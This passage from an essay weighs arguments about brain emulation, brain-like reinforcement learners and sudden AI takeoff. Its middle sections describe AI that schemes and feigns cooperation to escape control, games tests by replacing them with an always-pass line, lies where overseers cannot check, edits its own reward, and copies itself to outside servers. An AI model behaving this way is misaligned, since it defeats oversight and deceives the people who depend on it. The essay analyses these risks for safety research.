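He also assumes that people could understand an emulation as a person, so psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. Unlike those who screen humans, they could restart the same mind from a saved state and try different questions. But they developed their methods by studying people who have bodies and live at ordinary speed. An interview may not reveal what someone would do if they had a thousand copies of themselves and almost no one could stop them.

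On this view, even an emulation that turned out badly would be easier to stop than other AI. The world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over, and the brain's messy structure would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, objects that AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful than emulations anyway, so starting with emulation means two dangerous transitions. Eth replies that the transition to emulation would be relatively mild, and that fast, carefully chosen emulations would make the second transition safer because they would be more likely than ordinary humans to succeed in building safe AI.

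Invented numbers show what this disagreement turns on. Suppose AI built from scratch carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if humans build it and 10 per cent if emulations do, and that the arrival of emulation carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. Starting with emulation then gives a total risk of

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 per cent,

which is better than 20. But if emulations reduced the later risk only to 16 per cent, the total would be 20.2 per cent and Bostrom would be right.

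### Would the research produce brain-like AI first?

A project that aims at emulation may instead produce brain-like AI. Bostrom considers this more dangerous than a designed system because it would be messier, and more dangerous than an emulation because it would lack the compassion of a copied person. Eth accepts this and draws safety as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first gets less safe, and then much safer as it approaches a complete copy. A project that gets most of the way and stops could leave the world with AI that is close to the least safe point on the curve.

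Researchers will probably understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. An AI company would need only the parts that make learning efficient and would not have to copy anyone's memories or conscience. By the time emulation is close, the partial results would be strong enough to give such a company every reason to use them. Keeping them secret would be difficult because the project would need many kinds of specialist for many years. Machine learning could fill gaps in the model, but it is easier to train a component that works than one that works the way the human original does. Each such patch could make the system more capable but less like the person whose values were supposed to keep it safe.

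The earlier numbers can include this danger. Suppose brain-like AI carries a 40 per cent risk, that a push for emulation has a probability p of producing it first, and that without the push AI built from scratch would come first. The push then reduces the total risk only if

0.40p + 0.145(1 − p) < 0.20,

which requires p to be below about 22 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for the true value. Detailed brain data seem to have contributed little to modern AI so far, but that may only reflect how little anyone has managed to extract.

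Eth would deal with this by speeding up only the technologies that help emulation more than brain-like AI. He recommends nanoscale probes that could record inside the synapses of a living brain, because emulation needs more detail and brain-like AI needs more conceptual understanding. But probes that revealed how circuits work would surely improve conceptual understanding too. Mapping the brain's wiring looks safer, because a static map does not directly reveal the rules by which connections change. However, an emulation needs those rules to learn, and without them the emulated person couldn't form lasting memories. Mapping first may delay the spillover into brain-like AI, but I see no way to finish a useful emulation without that spillover.

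### Copies, edits and spare hardware

Once an emulation works, its safety depends heavily on who controls the file. Eth expects public debate to favour copying ethical people first, but he concedes that in Hanson's competitive economy employers would select for profit instead. An emulation would presumably refuse edits that changed its values, but its owner might make them without asking. Even unedited copies could be dangerous in large numbers. The loyal armies that Shulman imagined would have human values, but only those of one soldier whom a government had chosen for obedience.

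The claim that an emulation could not take over also assumes that few emulations would exist at first. If a spiking network is detailed enough to emulate a brain, a machine of 10^20 FLOPS could in principle run 100 people at human speed, or one person at 100 times human speed, as soon as the model worked. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a signal arrives could cut the computing needed by several orders of magnitude, which would allow many more emulations. Memory would limit the number of copies, and the links between chips would limit their speed. If emulation requires simulating electrophysiology, however, the same machine would take 100 days to simulate one day of brain activity, and society would have time to adjust while hardware improved.

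A sudden jump is therefore most likely if computers are ready long before neuroscience is. Scanning a brain would require thousands of microscopes, so other people would have years of notice that it was happening. They would have much less notice of the final step, which might be a software fix that turns a stored scan into a working mind.

### The moral standing of test emulations

Developers would probably run many faulty emulations before producing a good one, and some of the faulty ones might suffer. The safety argument depends only on an emulation acting from human motives, whether or not it feels anything. But a model that reproduced the causes of a person's behaviour would also reproduce whatever makes that person cry out in pain, so developers could not easily dismiss its distress as imitation. Losing a body might itself be harmful, since people and animals deprived of sensation or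 movement develop problems in brain function.

Developers could keep tests of emulations short, give them a simulated body and store failed versions instead of deleting them. These precautions would reduce the possible harm, but whether a mind that exists for 30 seconds can suffer would remain an open question. The same problem would arise with emulated mice, before anyone scans a human brain.

### Is there enough time?

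Some people want to speed up emulation because other AI may arrive soon and be dangerous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could reduce the risk while the world first develops human-level AI and superintelligence. They could do so only if they arrived in time, which in the British "Take-Off" scenario would mean before 2029. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the first complete connectome of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, within one or two years.

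Advanced AI might shorten the remaining work on the human brain from decades to years, but emulation would then arrive after the AI it was meant to make safe. It could still be useful if governments held AI at that level for long enough to complete an emulation. Without such a pause, a crash programme would spend the critical years producing partial knowledge of the brain, which would help the builders of brain-like AI more than those who want an emulation. The case for speeding up emulation is much stronger if other kinds of AI are still decades away, as Hanson assumed.

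## How would a brain-like reinforcement learner work, and what would it want?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects advanced AI to be a brain-like reinforcement learner, a machine that learns the way the brain does and pursues whatever its built-in rewards have trained it to value. He is more worried than Eth, who accepted that brain-like AI would be more dangerous than a faithful emulation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that without safety techniques that nobody has invented yet, the machine would pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape human control.

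### A learner and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, which he last revised in January 2026, he argues that more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume starts life useless and becomes useful only by learning. This Learning Subsystem includes the striatum, the cerebellum and the cortex, the folded outer layer involved in vision, language and planning. The genome supplies its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so it isn't a blank slate. A programmer makes similar choices for a neural network before training it from random weights. The subsystem's content comes from experience, which the cortex uses to gradually build a world model.

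The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares it in *Two subsystems* to the part of a tax program that lists which form goes with which state. The genome hard-codes specific rules, such as raising goosebumps in the cold or making food more rewarding when the body is short of it. Some rules need no learning. For example, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and triggers another circuit that makes the mouse run.

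Other rules train the Learning Subsystem by sending it rewards. A squirrel and a human may have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human brainstem rewards social status, so the two animals learn very different things. However, the genome can attach rewards only to cues that simple circuits can detect, such as a sweet taste or the sound of a scream. It can't attach one directly to debt or soy sauce, because neurons come to represent those ideas through learning.

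### The gym or the café

Byrnes's *Big picture of motivation* describes someone who thinks of going to the gym and then considers the café instead. Suppose she is leaving work on a cold evening. Her cortex produces the thought of the gym, and her world model fills in the walk, the sore legs and the pleasant tiredness afterwards. A learned value estimate, which predicts how much reward a plan will bring, scores this plan 3. She then imagines a hot chocolate at the café, which scores 5, so she goes there.

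When she drinks the chocolate, circuits in her brainstem detect sugar and warmth and send a reward. If the chocolate is watery, the reward might be only 2, and her brain then lowers its estimate. The simplest version of the learning rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.2, the café's score falls from 5 to 4.4, so she will still prefer it tomorrow. After five equally disappointing visits the score drops just below 3, and the gym wins.

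Engineers call this arrangement model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor chooses, the critic estimates value, and the world model predicts the result of each choice. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to be a new variation on it, closer to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero than to a language model. In his view, even a wish to understand the universe ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. He rejects the idea of a rational cortex struggling against primitive urges because the two subsystems work together.

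### How it would differ from a language model

A language model gets much of its ability by copying human text, and Byrnes argues that the brain has no equally direct way to copy. A child watching a skateboarder sees his movements but doesn't receive the commands his brain sent to his legs. She has to want to copy him, which is less likely if she despises him. A brain-like learner would get its skills by pursuing plans that past rewards had taught it to value.

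Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to prove a difficult theorem: 10^−50 before training, 0.1 per cent after pre-training and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. But someone who needs the proof would care most about the jump from 0.1 to 30 per cent, which comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that the contrast will weaken if reinforcement learning keeps growing.

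A language model's weights normally stay the same after release. The model can use new information while it remains in the context window, the text the model can process at once. A brain-like learner would keep changing its weights as it worked, discarding ideas that failed and building on those that succeeded. This would let it master subjects nobody had taught it, but the results of a safety test would apply only to the machine as it was on the day of the test. Supervision would also be harder. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a start-up. A weaker AI couldn't check one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision would depend on months of learning that the weaker AI had missed.

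A language model also picks up human-like aims and habits from the behaviour it imitates, and post-training then strengthens some of them. A brain-like learner could study human aims in detail without adopting any. Byrnes gives the example of a woman with no social instincts who watches a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if she likes ice cream, but she feels no urge to fit in with Ahmed and doesn't care whether he gets any.

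Even early language models were useful, because a mediocre imitation of human writing can still help to draft an email. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like learner would not become useful early through imitation. He compares it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. Companies would therefore have few reasons to sell weak versions, and safety researchers would have little chance to study them in use. The argument is more convincing for office work than for physical work. A learner with the abilities of a rat might be valuable in a warehouse robot, and Byrnes allows that early versions could be profitable in robotics.

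### Why it might not care about people

Byrnes thinks a learner needs a few innate drives to become intelligent. Curiosity is probably one, and a tendency to pay attention to human speech may be another. He doesn't include compassion or guilt, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand science, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without being motivated by ethics. A company in a hurry could therefore leave compassion out and add a drive that no animal has had, such as increasing the balance of a bank account.

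He expects the bank-balance drive to work well at first, while the AI can earn money only in ordinary ways. A more capable AI would discover that it could also borrow the money or break into the bank's website. The reward function would count that money the same way, regardless of what its programmers intended. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it already happens in simple systems. For example, an AI rewarded for passing software tests may be able to score just as well by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

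Adding penalties would not necessarily solve the problem. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest report earns an AI 5 points, a flattering lie earns 8, and getting caught costs 20. If its overseers catch a fraction p of its lies, a lie earns on average

8 − 20p,

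which is more than 5 only if p is below 15 per cent. Overseers who catch 30 per cent of lies might therefore feel safe. But if the AI learns which statements they are able to check, it can be honest about those and lie about everything else, where p is close to zero. The penalty will have taught it caution instead of honesty. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on actions and the state of the outside world, and he argues that all such functions eventually produce AI that schemes.

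The AI's goals could also diverge from its reward function, because it would choose plans by its value estimate before any reward arrived. Many people similarly refuse an addictive drug that would produce a large reward, because they expect addiction to ruin their lives and so assign the plan a low value. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. Most of us would applaud them, but a programmer would be alarmed if an AI edited its own reward function to protect its current goals. Continual learning corrects many bad estimates soon after the AI acts on them, but that is too late if the action is irreversible, such as sending a copy of the AI to an outside server. It also can't correct an estimate in time if the AI avoids the experience that would show the estimate was wrong.

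Developers of language models often train a network to predict which outputs people will like, and use its predictions as the reward instead of writing one by hand. Byrnes thinks this works because they train the model only lightly on that reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. When they train it more heavily, the model finds nonsense that scores well. A brain-like learner would have no pre-trained behaviour to stay close to, so light training would leave it incompetent, while heavier training would reward it for any plan that fooled the network.

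The neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but reaches a more comforting conclusion. He argues that a copy of the cortex would have no goals of its own, and so would be no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AI that did useful work would also need drives, and Hawkins says little about how to design them.

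Byrnes has a good case that intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine care about people. He also makes a stronger claim, that a brain-like reinforcement learner that seemed kind would almost certainly be scheming. This is much harder to assess because nobody has built such a machine. The claim depends on the machine having many chances to break rules unnoticed, and on small successes teaching it a general preference for doing so.

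### Could engineers copy human social instincts?

Byrnes finds some hope in people, who are also reinforcement learners on his theory. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know. If he is right about how the brain works, some reward functions must be able to produce such refusals. Engineers also have an advantage over evolution because they can write an AI's innate drives directly.

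Byrnes's explanation is that human rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking. A simple circuit can detect a large spider in view and make the sight unpleasant. People stay afraid when they close their eyes, although this circuit alone would teach them to feel safe. He suggests that the brain also learns to send a similar signal at the thought of a spider nearby. In the same way, a friend's suffering could hurt even when the friend is far away. A person who lies without getting caught may still feel bad, because the unpleasant signal comes from thinking about the lie.

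*Social drives 1* divides the relevant rewards into four streams, which Byrnes calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Approval could change the woman's decision about the gym. If she imagines a friend admiring her for going, she immediately feels a little pride, which raises the gym's score even if the friend never finds out. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain how they started. Byrnes replied that social patterns might first arise for other reasons and only later become something people value.

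Copying the whole human system would be risky. People can feel schadenfreude, which is pleasure in someone else's misfortune, and the desire for approval can make them cruel if the friends they admire are cruel. Designers would have to select the parts that produce kindness without knowing how much those parts depend on the rest of the system or on a human childhood.

Nobody can yet write even the kind human drives as a reward function. Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and following norms would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code. That would be encouragingly short, but he admits that the brain circuits involved could be a complicated mess. He proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, but says it still needs experimental support. He also complains that reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to choosing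 the reward and hundreds of pages to maximising it.

Even if engineers identified the right circuits, they would still have to connect the drive to the right idea. Code can easily read a bank balance, but "humans remain in control" is an abstract concept. A machine that learns from scratch would store it somewhere in an enormous, unlabelled world model, if it had formed the concept at all. Researchers could search for it with interpretability tools, which examine what a network's internal activity represents. But the model would keep changing as the machine learned, so they might have to stop the machine repeatedly and search again, while less careful competitors let their machines run.

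The designers would also have to decide how closely the machine's desires should follow the reward. If training continues indefinitely, the machine may learn to exploit every mistake in the reward function. Byrnes's example is an AI that kidnaps people's families to make them give it good ratings. Stopping training earlier could prevent this, but the machine's desires would then depend on the order of its experiences, and they might generalize badly to new situations.

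### Is Byrnes right about the brain?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain performs reinforcement learning, partly because they use the term differently. Byrnes concedes that the brain doesn't run the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. He uses the older, broader meaning from psychology, in which animals tend to repeat actions that had good results. This describes much behaviour reasonably well, but it gives an engineer far less guidance than an algorithm would.

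Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch has supporters, including the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly. Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must control whatever useful things a newborn does, and Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that cortical control of movement emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Other evidence comes from the cerebellum, where some 50 billion tiny cells mix incoming signals. The genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify every connection. If the local wiring is random, the brain can use the output only by learning what it means.

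Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably disagree, by Byrnes's own account, because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Other researchers compare evolution to pre-training, which would give the cortex useful abilities from the start. Evidence from newborns can't settle this, because even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The genome could also direct a circuit to mature after birth, so a skill that appears late may still be innate. If evolution did build social knowledge into the cortex, engineers who copied only its learning rules and a few rewards might get much less of the human kindness that Byrnes hopes for.

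Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* takes a position close to Byrnes's and praises his synthesis. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex. If this is right, engineers may need to work out many such signals as well as a general learning algorithm.

Some machine-learning researchers think deep learning has already captured the main principles of the cortex. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both machine learning and neuroscience, has written that deep learning has uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, and some infer from this that the exact algorithm matters less than the amount of training. But these designs mostly learn from similar data in similar ways, so their comparable performance is weak evidence about a learner that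 works differently. Byrnes answers that anyone who really understood the cortex could build a simulation with its abilities, and that existing simulations are only toy models.

He also points to how quickly people learn. A person can learn to drive with a little instruction and about a week of practice, while he estimates that teaching an AI takes 15 years and $5 billion. Readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected that a new driver already has years of experience of the physical world, and that people have spent more than a century adapting cars and roads to human abilities. They are right that a fair comparison should count the driver's childhood as training. The example shows that people transfer old knowledge to new tasks very well, but it doesn't show that the cortex has a secret algorithm.

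If the cortex and a language model both work mainly by building a predictive model of the world, language models may lack the systems below the cortex that direct attention, choose actions and supply drives. *Steering subsystems* warns that developers may be unable to resist adding such systems to language models, because doing so could quickly make the models more capable. It also argues that aligning a steering subsystem may be simpler than aligning everything it steers. A language model with such an addition would start with the human-like habits that Byrnes's learner lacks. How long it kept them would depend on how strongly the new rewards changed it.

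## Could a brain-like learner take off suddenly on little computing power?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest general ability to far beyond human ability. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to get through it in two years at most, and possibly within a week. In *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines a small group whose obscure research program becomes a superintelligence, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, while the rest of the world still looks much as it does today. He published the argument in June 2025 and added a note defending it in July 2026. It has three premises:

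1. Human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack.
2. An efficient version of this algorithm could train from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming graphics chip (GPU).
3. Once a machine running the algorithm does anything impressive that language models can't, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would make it superintelligent.

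Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years, whereas the language-model scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes expects little or no use of the system before it becomes superintelligent, even inside the group that builds it. The experiments would cost too little to require revenue, and engineers' time would be better spent improving the current version than preparing it for customers. Once the method became known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system. He guesses, without much confidence, that the algorithm is 5 to 25 years away.

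Older versions of this argument, especially those of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, relied heavily on AI that redesigns itself. Byrnes's version doesn't. He uses a rule of thumb from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further.

People who expect a sharp takeoff from language models usually think that progress is hard and getting harder, but that millions of AIs doing research will overcome this. Byrnes thinks progress will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so a few humans could do the work. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the takeoff, but an AI that good at research would already be dangerous.

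### How much computing would it take?

Byrnes defended his hardware premise in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He started from Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and lowered its figures. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation (FLOP), the brain performs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can perform 8.3 × 10^13.

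Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking-network emulation is 10^18, or 10,000 times as much. Byrnes attributes such gaps to the difference between running an algorithm and simulating the hardware that runs it. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer struggled to make a perfect software copy of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example makes a large saving in computing power plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the saving would be for a brain. Byrnes suggests perhaps 100-fold and admits that he doesn't justify the number.

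Byrnes gave 75 per cent odds that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 3,000 times more, though for a less demanding kind of AI. Byrnes's odds assume that researchers have spent about three years refining the algorithm after learning how to build such a mind, but in *Foom & Doom 1* the takeoff would be over by then. He replies that most of the refinement would happen earlier, while the program still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it.

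Training a brain-like learner takes more computing than running it, but perhaps not much more. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP per second, 20 years comes to 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes later estimated that training would take 1,000 times less computing than developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if the comparison is with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who doubts sudden takeoff, gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

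The table converts these figures into time and money. It uses the commenter's price throughout and assumes that an H100, a data-centre GPU, performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Real training would take longer, because chips never work at full speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 | Time on ten H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks on one RTX 4090 | 1 × 10^20 | 2 weeks | 3 hours | $70 |
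| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 8 years | 23 days | $13,000 |
| 20 years of a brain, at Byrnes's rate | 6 × 10^22 | 24 years | 73 days | $42,000 |
| Human lifetime, commenter's figure | 3 × 10^23 | 115 years | 1 year | $200,000 |
| Cannell, low | 10^24 | 380 years | 3 years | $670,000 |
| Cannell, high | 10^26 | 38,000 years | 320 years | $67 million |

Byrnes writes of training on one gaming GPU and of training in "maybe a couple weeks", but two weeks on an RTX 4090 supplies only 1/200 of the computing he estimates is needed. He resolves most of this conflict in a footnote, where he assumes something like ten H100s for the two-week figure. These would deliver 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. He also says there that a lone gaming GPU might take "many months", but at the speed he quotes for the RTX 4090, it would take nearly eight years. Finishing in eight months would require about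 10^15 operations per second, which GPUs of that generation reach only in low-precision arithmetic and under good conditions.

The estimates based on the brain also disagree. Ten H100s would get through 20 years of experience in 73 days. Finishing in two weeks would require cutting the computation by another factor of five, perhaps by leaving out sleep and other inefficient parts of childhood learning. The commenter's lifetime figure is 15 times Byrnes's training figure. A lifetime may also be the wrong measure, because a child benefits from evolution, which involved far more experience than any one person has. Another commenter argued for an estimate between one based on a lifetime and one based on evolution.

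For governments, the cost matters more than the number of chips. A university group or a small company could pay $13,000 or $200,000, so even if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of ten, there would be thousands of possible builders. There would be far fewer at Cannell's upper estimate of $67 million.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell agrees with Byrnes that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second, but they disagree about how well a GPU could do the same work. A synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch its data from separate memory. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that one GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. It would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network, and they could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

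Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for one gaming GPU. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. That much would not fit, but Byrnes also argues that most memories are dormant at any moment, so they needn't all be on the GPU at once.

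If Cannell is right about memory, nobody will train such a system on a gaming PC. But Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight data-centre GPUs for less than $10 an hour. At that price, 1,000 GPUs would cost about $1,250 an hour, or $420,000 for two weeks, which many companies could afford.

Cannell argues more broadly that AI has limited room to improve on the brain's design. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell calculates that a million-fold improvement would leave roughly one electronvolt for each synaptic operation, too little for reliable conventional computing. He adds that evolution reached similar designs in separate lineages and that engineers have since rediscovered them, so an undiscovered design many times better is unlikely.

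This is a good objection to a machine that thinks far better than a person on far less energy, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require one. The machine he describes would only have to match the brain at first. Its builders could then add more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. Even if it used 100 times the brain's ten watts, it would draw about as much electricity as a small heater.

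People learn from far fewer examples than current AI does, but an algorithm that matched them might not need less computing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, argues that most known ways to learn from less data, such as rehearsing imagined experiences in a world model, need more computing. It also attributes much of the human advantage to earlier knowledge. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or enemies, the time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

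Byrnes replied that his estimate comes mainly from the brain's rate of computation and only partly from how quickly people learn. He also pointed out that people born blind or deafblind are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss most of the usual sensory data. The essay therefore doesn't refute his figure. It does remove one common reason for believing it, because an AI that learned as quickly as a child might still need a data centre.

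### Would someone have found the algorithm already?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that takeoff will be gradual. He reasons that if an invention would be enormously profitable, many people will work on it, and they will build and sell weaker versions before the best one. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

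Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcases and the bat are weak evidence, since few people were looking for them. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, and causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. These are closer to the brain's case, because able people tried and failed at both. His best evidence is the human cortex, which does things no known algorithm can do and which nobody can yet explain.

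Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the general question. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors must have large effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so but produced almost no power. Chimpanzees share perhaps 95 per cent of the human brain's design but have had far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world.

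Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will sell each improvement. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change to a brain can open up many abilities at once. He also doubted that early AI would show up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but approving and distributing it takes far longer, and faster AI wouldn't change that unless it could get around the institutions involved.

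Yudkowsky's examples prove that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but not that it usually does. The reactor example is unusually favourable to his argument because a chain reaction has a sharp physical threshold. Christiano's argument is strongest where unfinished versions are worth money, as they were with language models. The dispute over Byrnes's learner therefore depends on whether an unfinished version would be useful.

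### Would the last stretch be short?

Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep a brain-like learner from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from being noticed. The learner couldn't copy people as a language model does, so it would attract attention only after it had learned language and done intellectual work that language models can't do. By then, he argues, it would have solved the hard problems. He challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive work but keep the machine below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. If its builders got stuck, he adds, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details they had missed.

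In a comment on the essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that efficiency would be the bottleneck. An early version of the algorithm might need 1,000 times more computing than the brain to reach the same level. That would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Byrnes's figures, the same as training GPT-4. A large company could afford this, so Greenblatt expects a costly version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also expects companies to combine the new algorithm with language models, which would produce useful systems sooner.

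Byrnes doubts the combination would help. Someone who automatically repeated whatever she heard would learn less than someone who stopped to ask what it meant. This suggests that the best brain-like learner would not imitate, but a company might sell an inferior mixture for years if customers found it useful.

Greenblatt also disputes Byrnes's conclusion from AlphaZero that getting well past human level takes little extra work. He estimates from the training records of a closely related program that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best one took 30 to 300 times more computing. If the same ratio applied to Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a superintelligence would cost between $400,000 and $4 million to train. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing. The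 same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times more computing and cost about $500 million. So even if human-level AI were cheap to train, superhuman AI might not be, though developers could avoid some of the expense by running many fast copies of a human-level system, which is part of what Byrnes means by superintelligence.

Another reader argued that because evolution can keep a change only if it is immediately useful, the brain's algorithm might combine about 20 separate improvements. Researchers who had found only a few of them would then have a weak or expensive AI for years. A further comment compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through a series of working machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in. A sudden result is therefore more likely if researchers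 copy the brain than if they develop their own algorithm one useful step at a time.

The history of language models partly tests whether algorithms improve in many small steps. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute less than another tenfold to innovations they didn't test. MIT FutureTech explains in an article about the same research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that most of the total came from innovations whose benefits grow with computing power.

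Byrnes builds on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, have made training less than ten times more efficient. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, chip-specific engineering 2.5 and better training data 8. He concludes that researchers soon get close to the best a given method can do, so a new method might also mature quickly. In a July 2026 note, he adds that the slower gains in language models came from their dependence on data and large computers, which a brain-like learner wouldn't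 share.

Byrnes calls the analogy weak evidence. It can also support the opposite view, because the innovations that mattered most for language models helped mainly in large training runs, and a researcher with one GPU might have seen little value in them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the same fact could be part of a case for or against an explosion in AI software, depending on one's other assumptions. The premise that the last stretch will be short has the least evidence of the three.

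### Could language models get there first?

If language models became superintelligent before anyone found the new algorithm, the rest of the argument would matter much less. Byrnes thinks this will never happen, though he admits he could be wrong and supports planning for it. One reader found his view reassuring, reasoning that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for a long time, so superintelligence may be decades away if language models stall. The commenter who estimated lifetime computing replied that training runs on the scale of a human life have only recently become affordable, so researchers can now test many ideas that were once too expensive to try. That commenter still put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20 per cent if current progress stalls.

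Language models might also discover the algorithm. Byrnes expects them to help as programming libraries and search engines do, and says he wouldn't much care if they did more, because the danger he describes begins after the discovery. The comparison with search engines looks weaker now that developers train models to propose improvements to AI. But who discovers the algorithm could matter a great deal. A lone researcher might publish it the same week, while a large company whose AI agents found it on the company's own machines could keep it secret for a while and use the time to run tests.

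### What would rules and tests miss?

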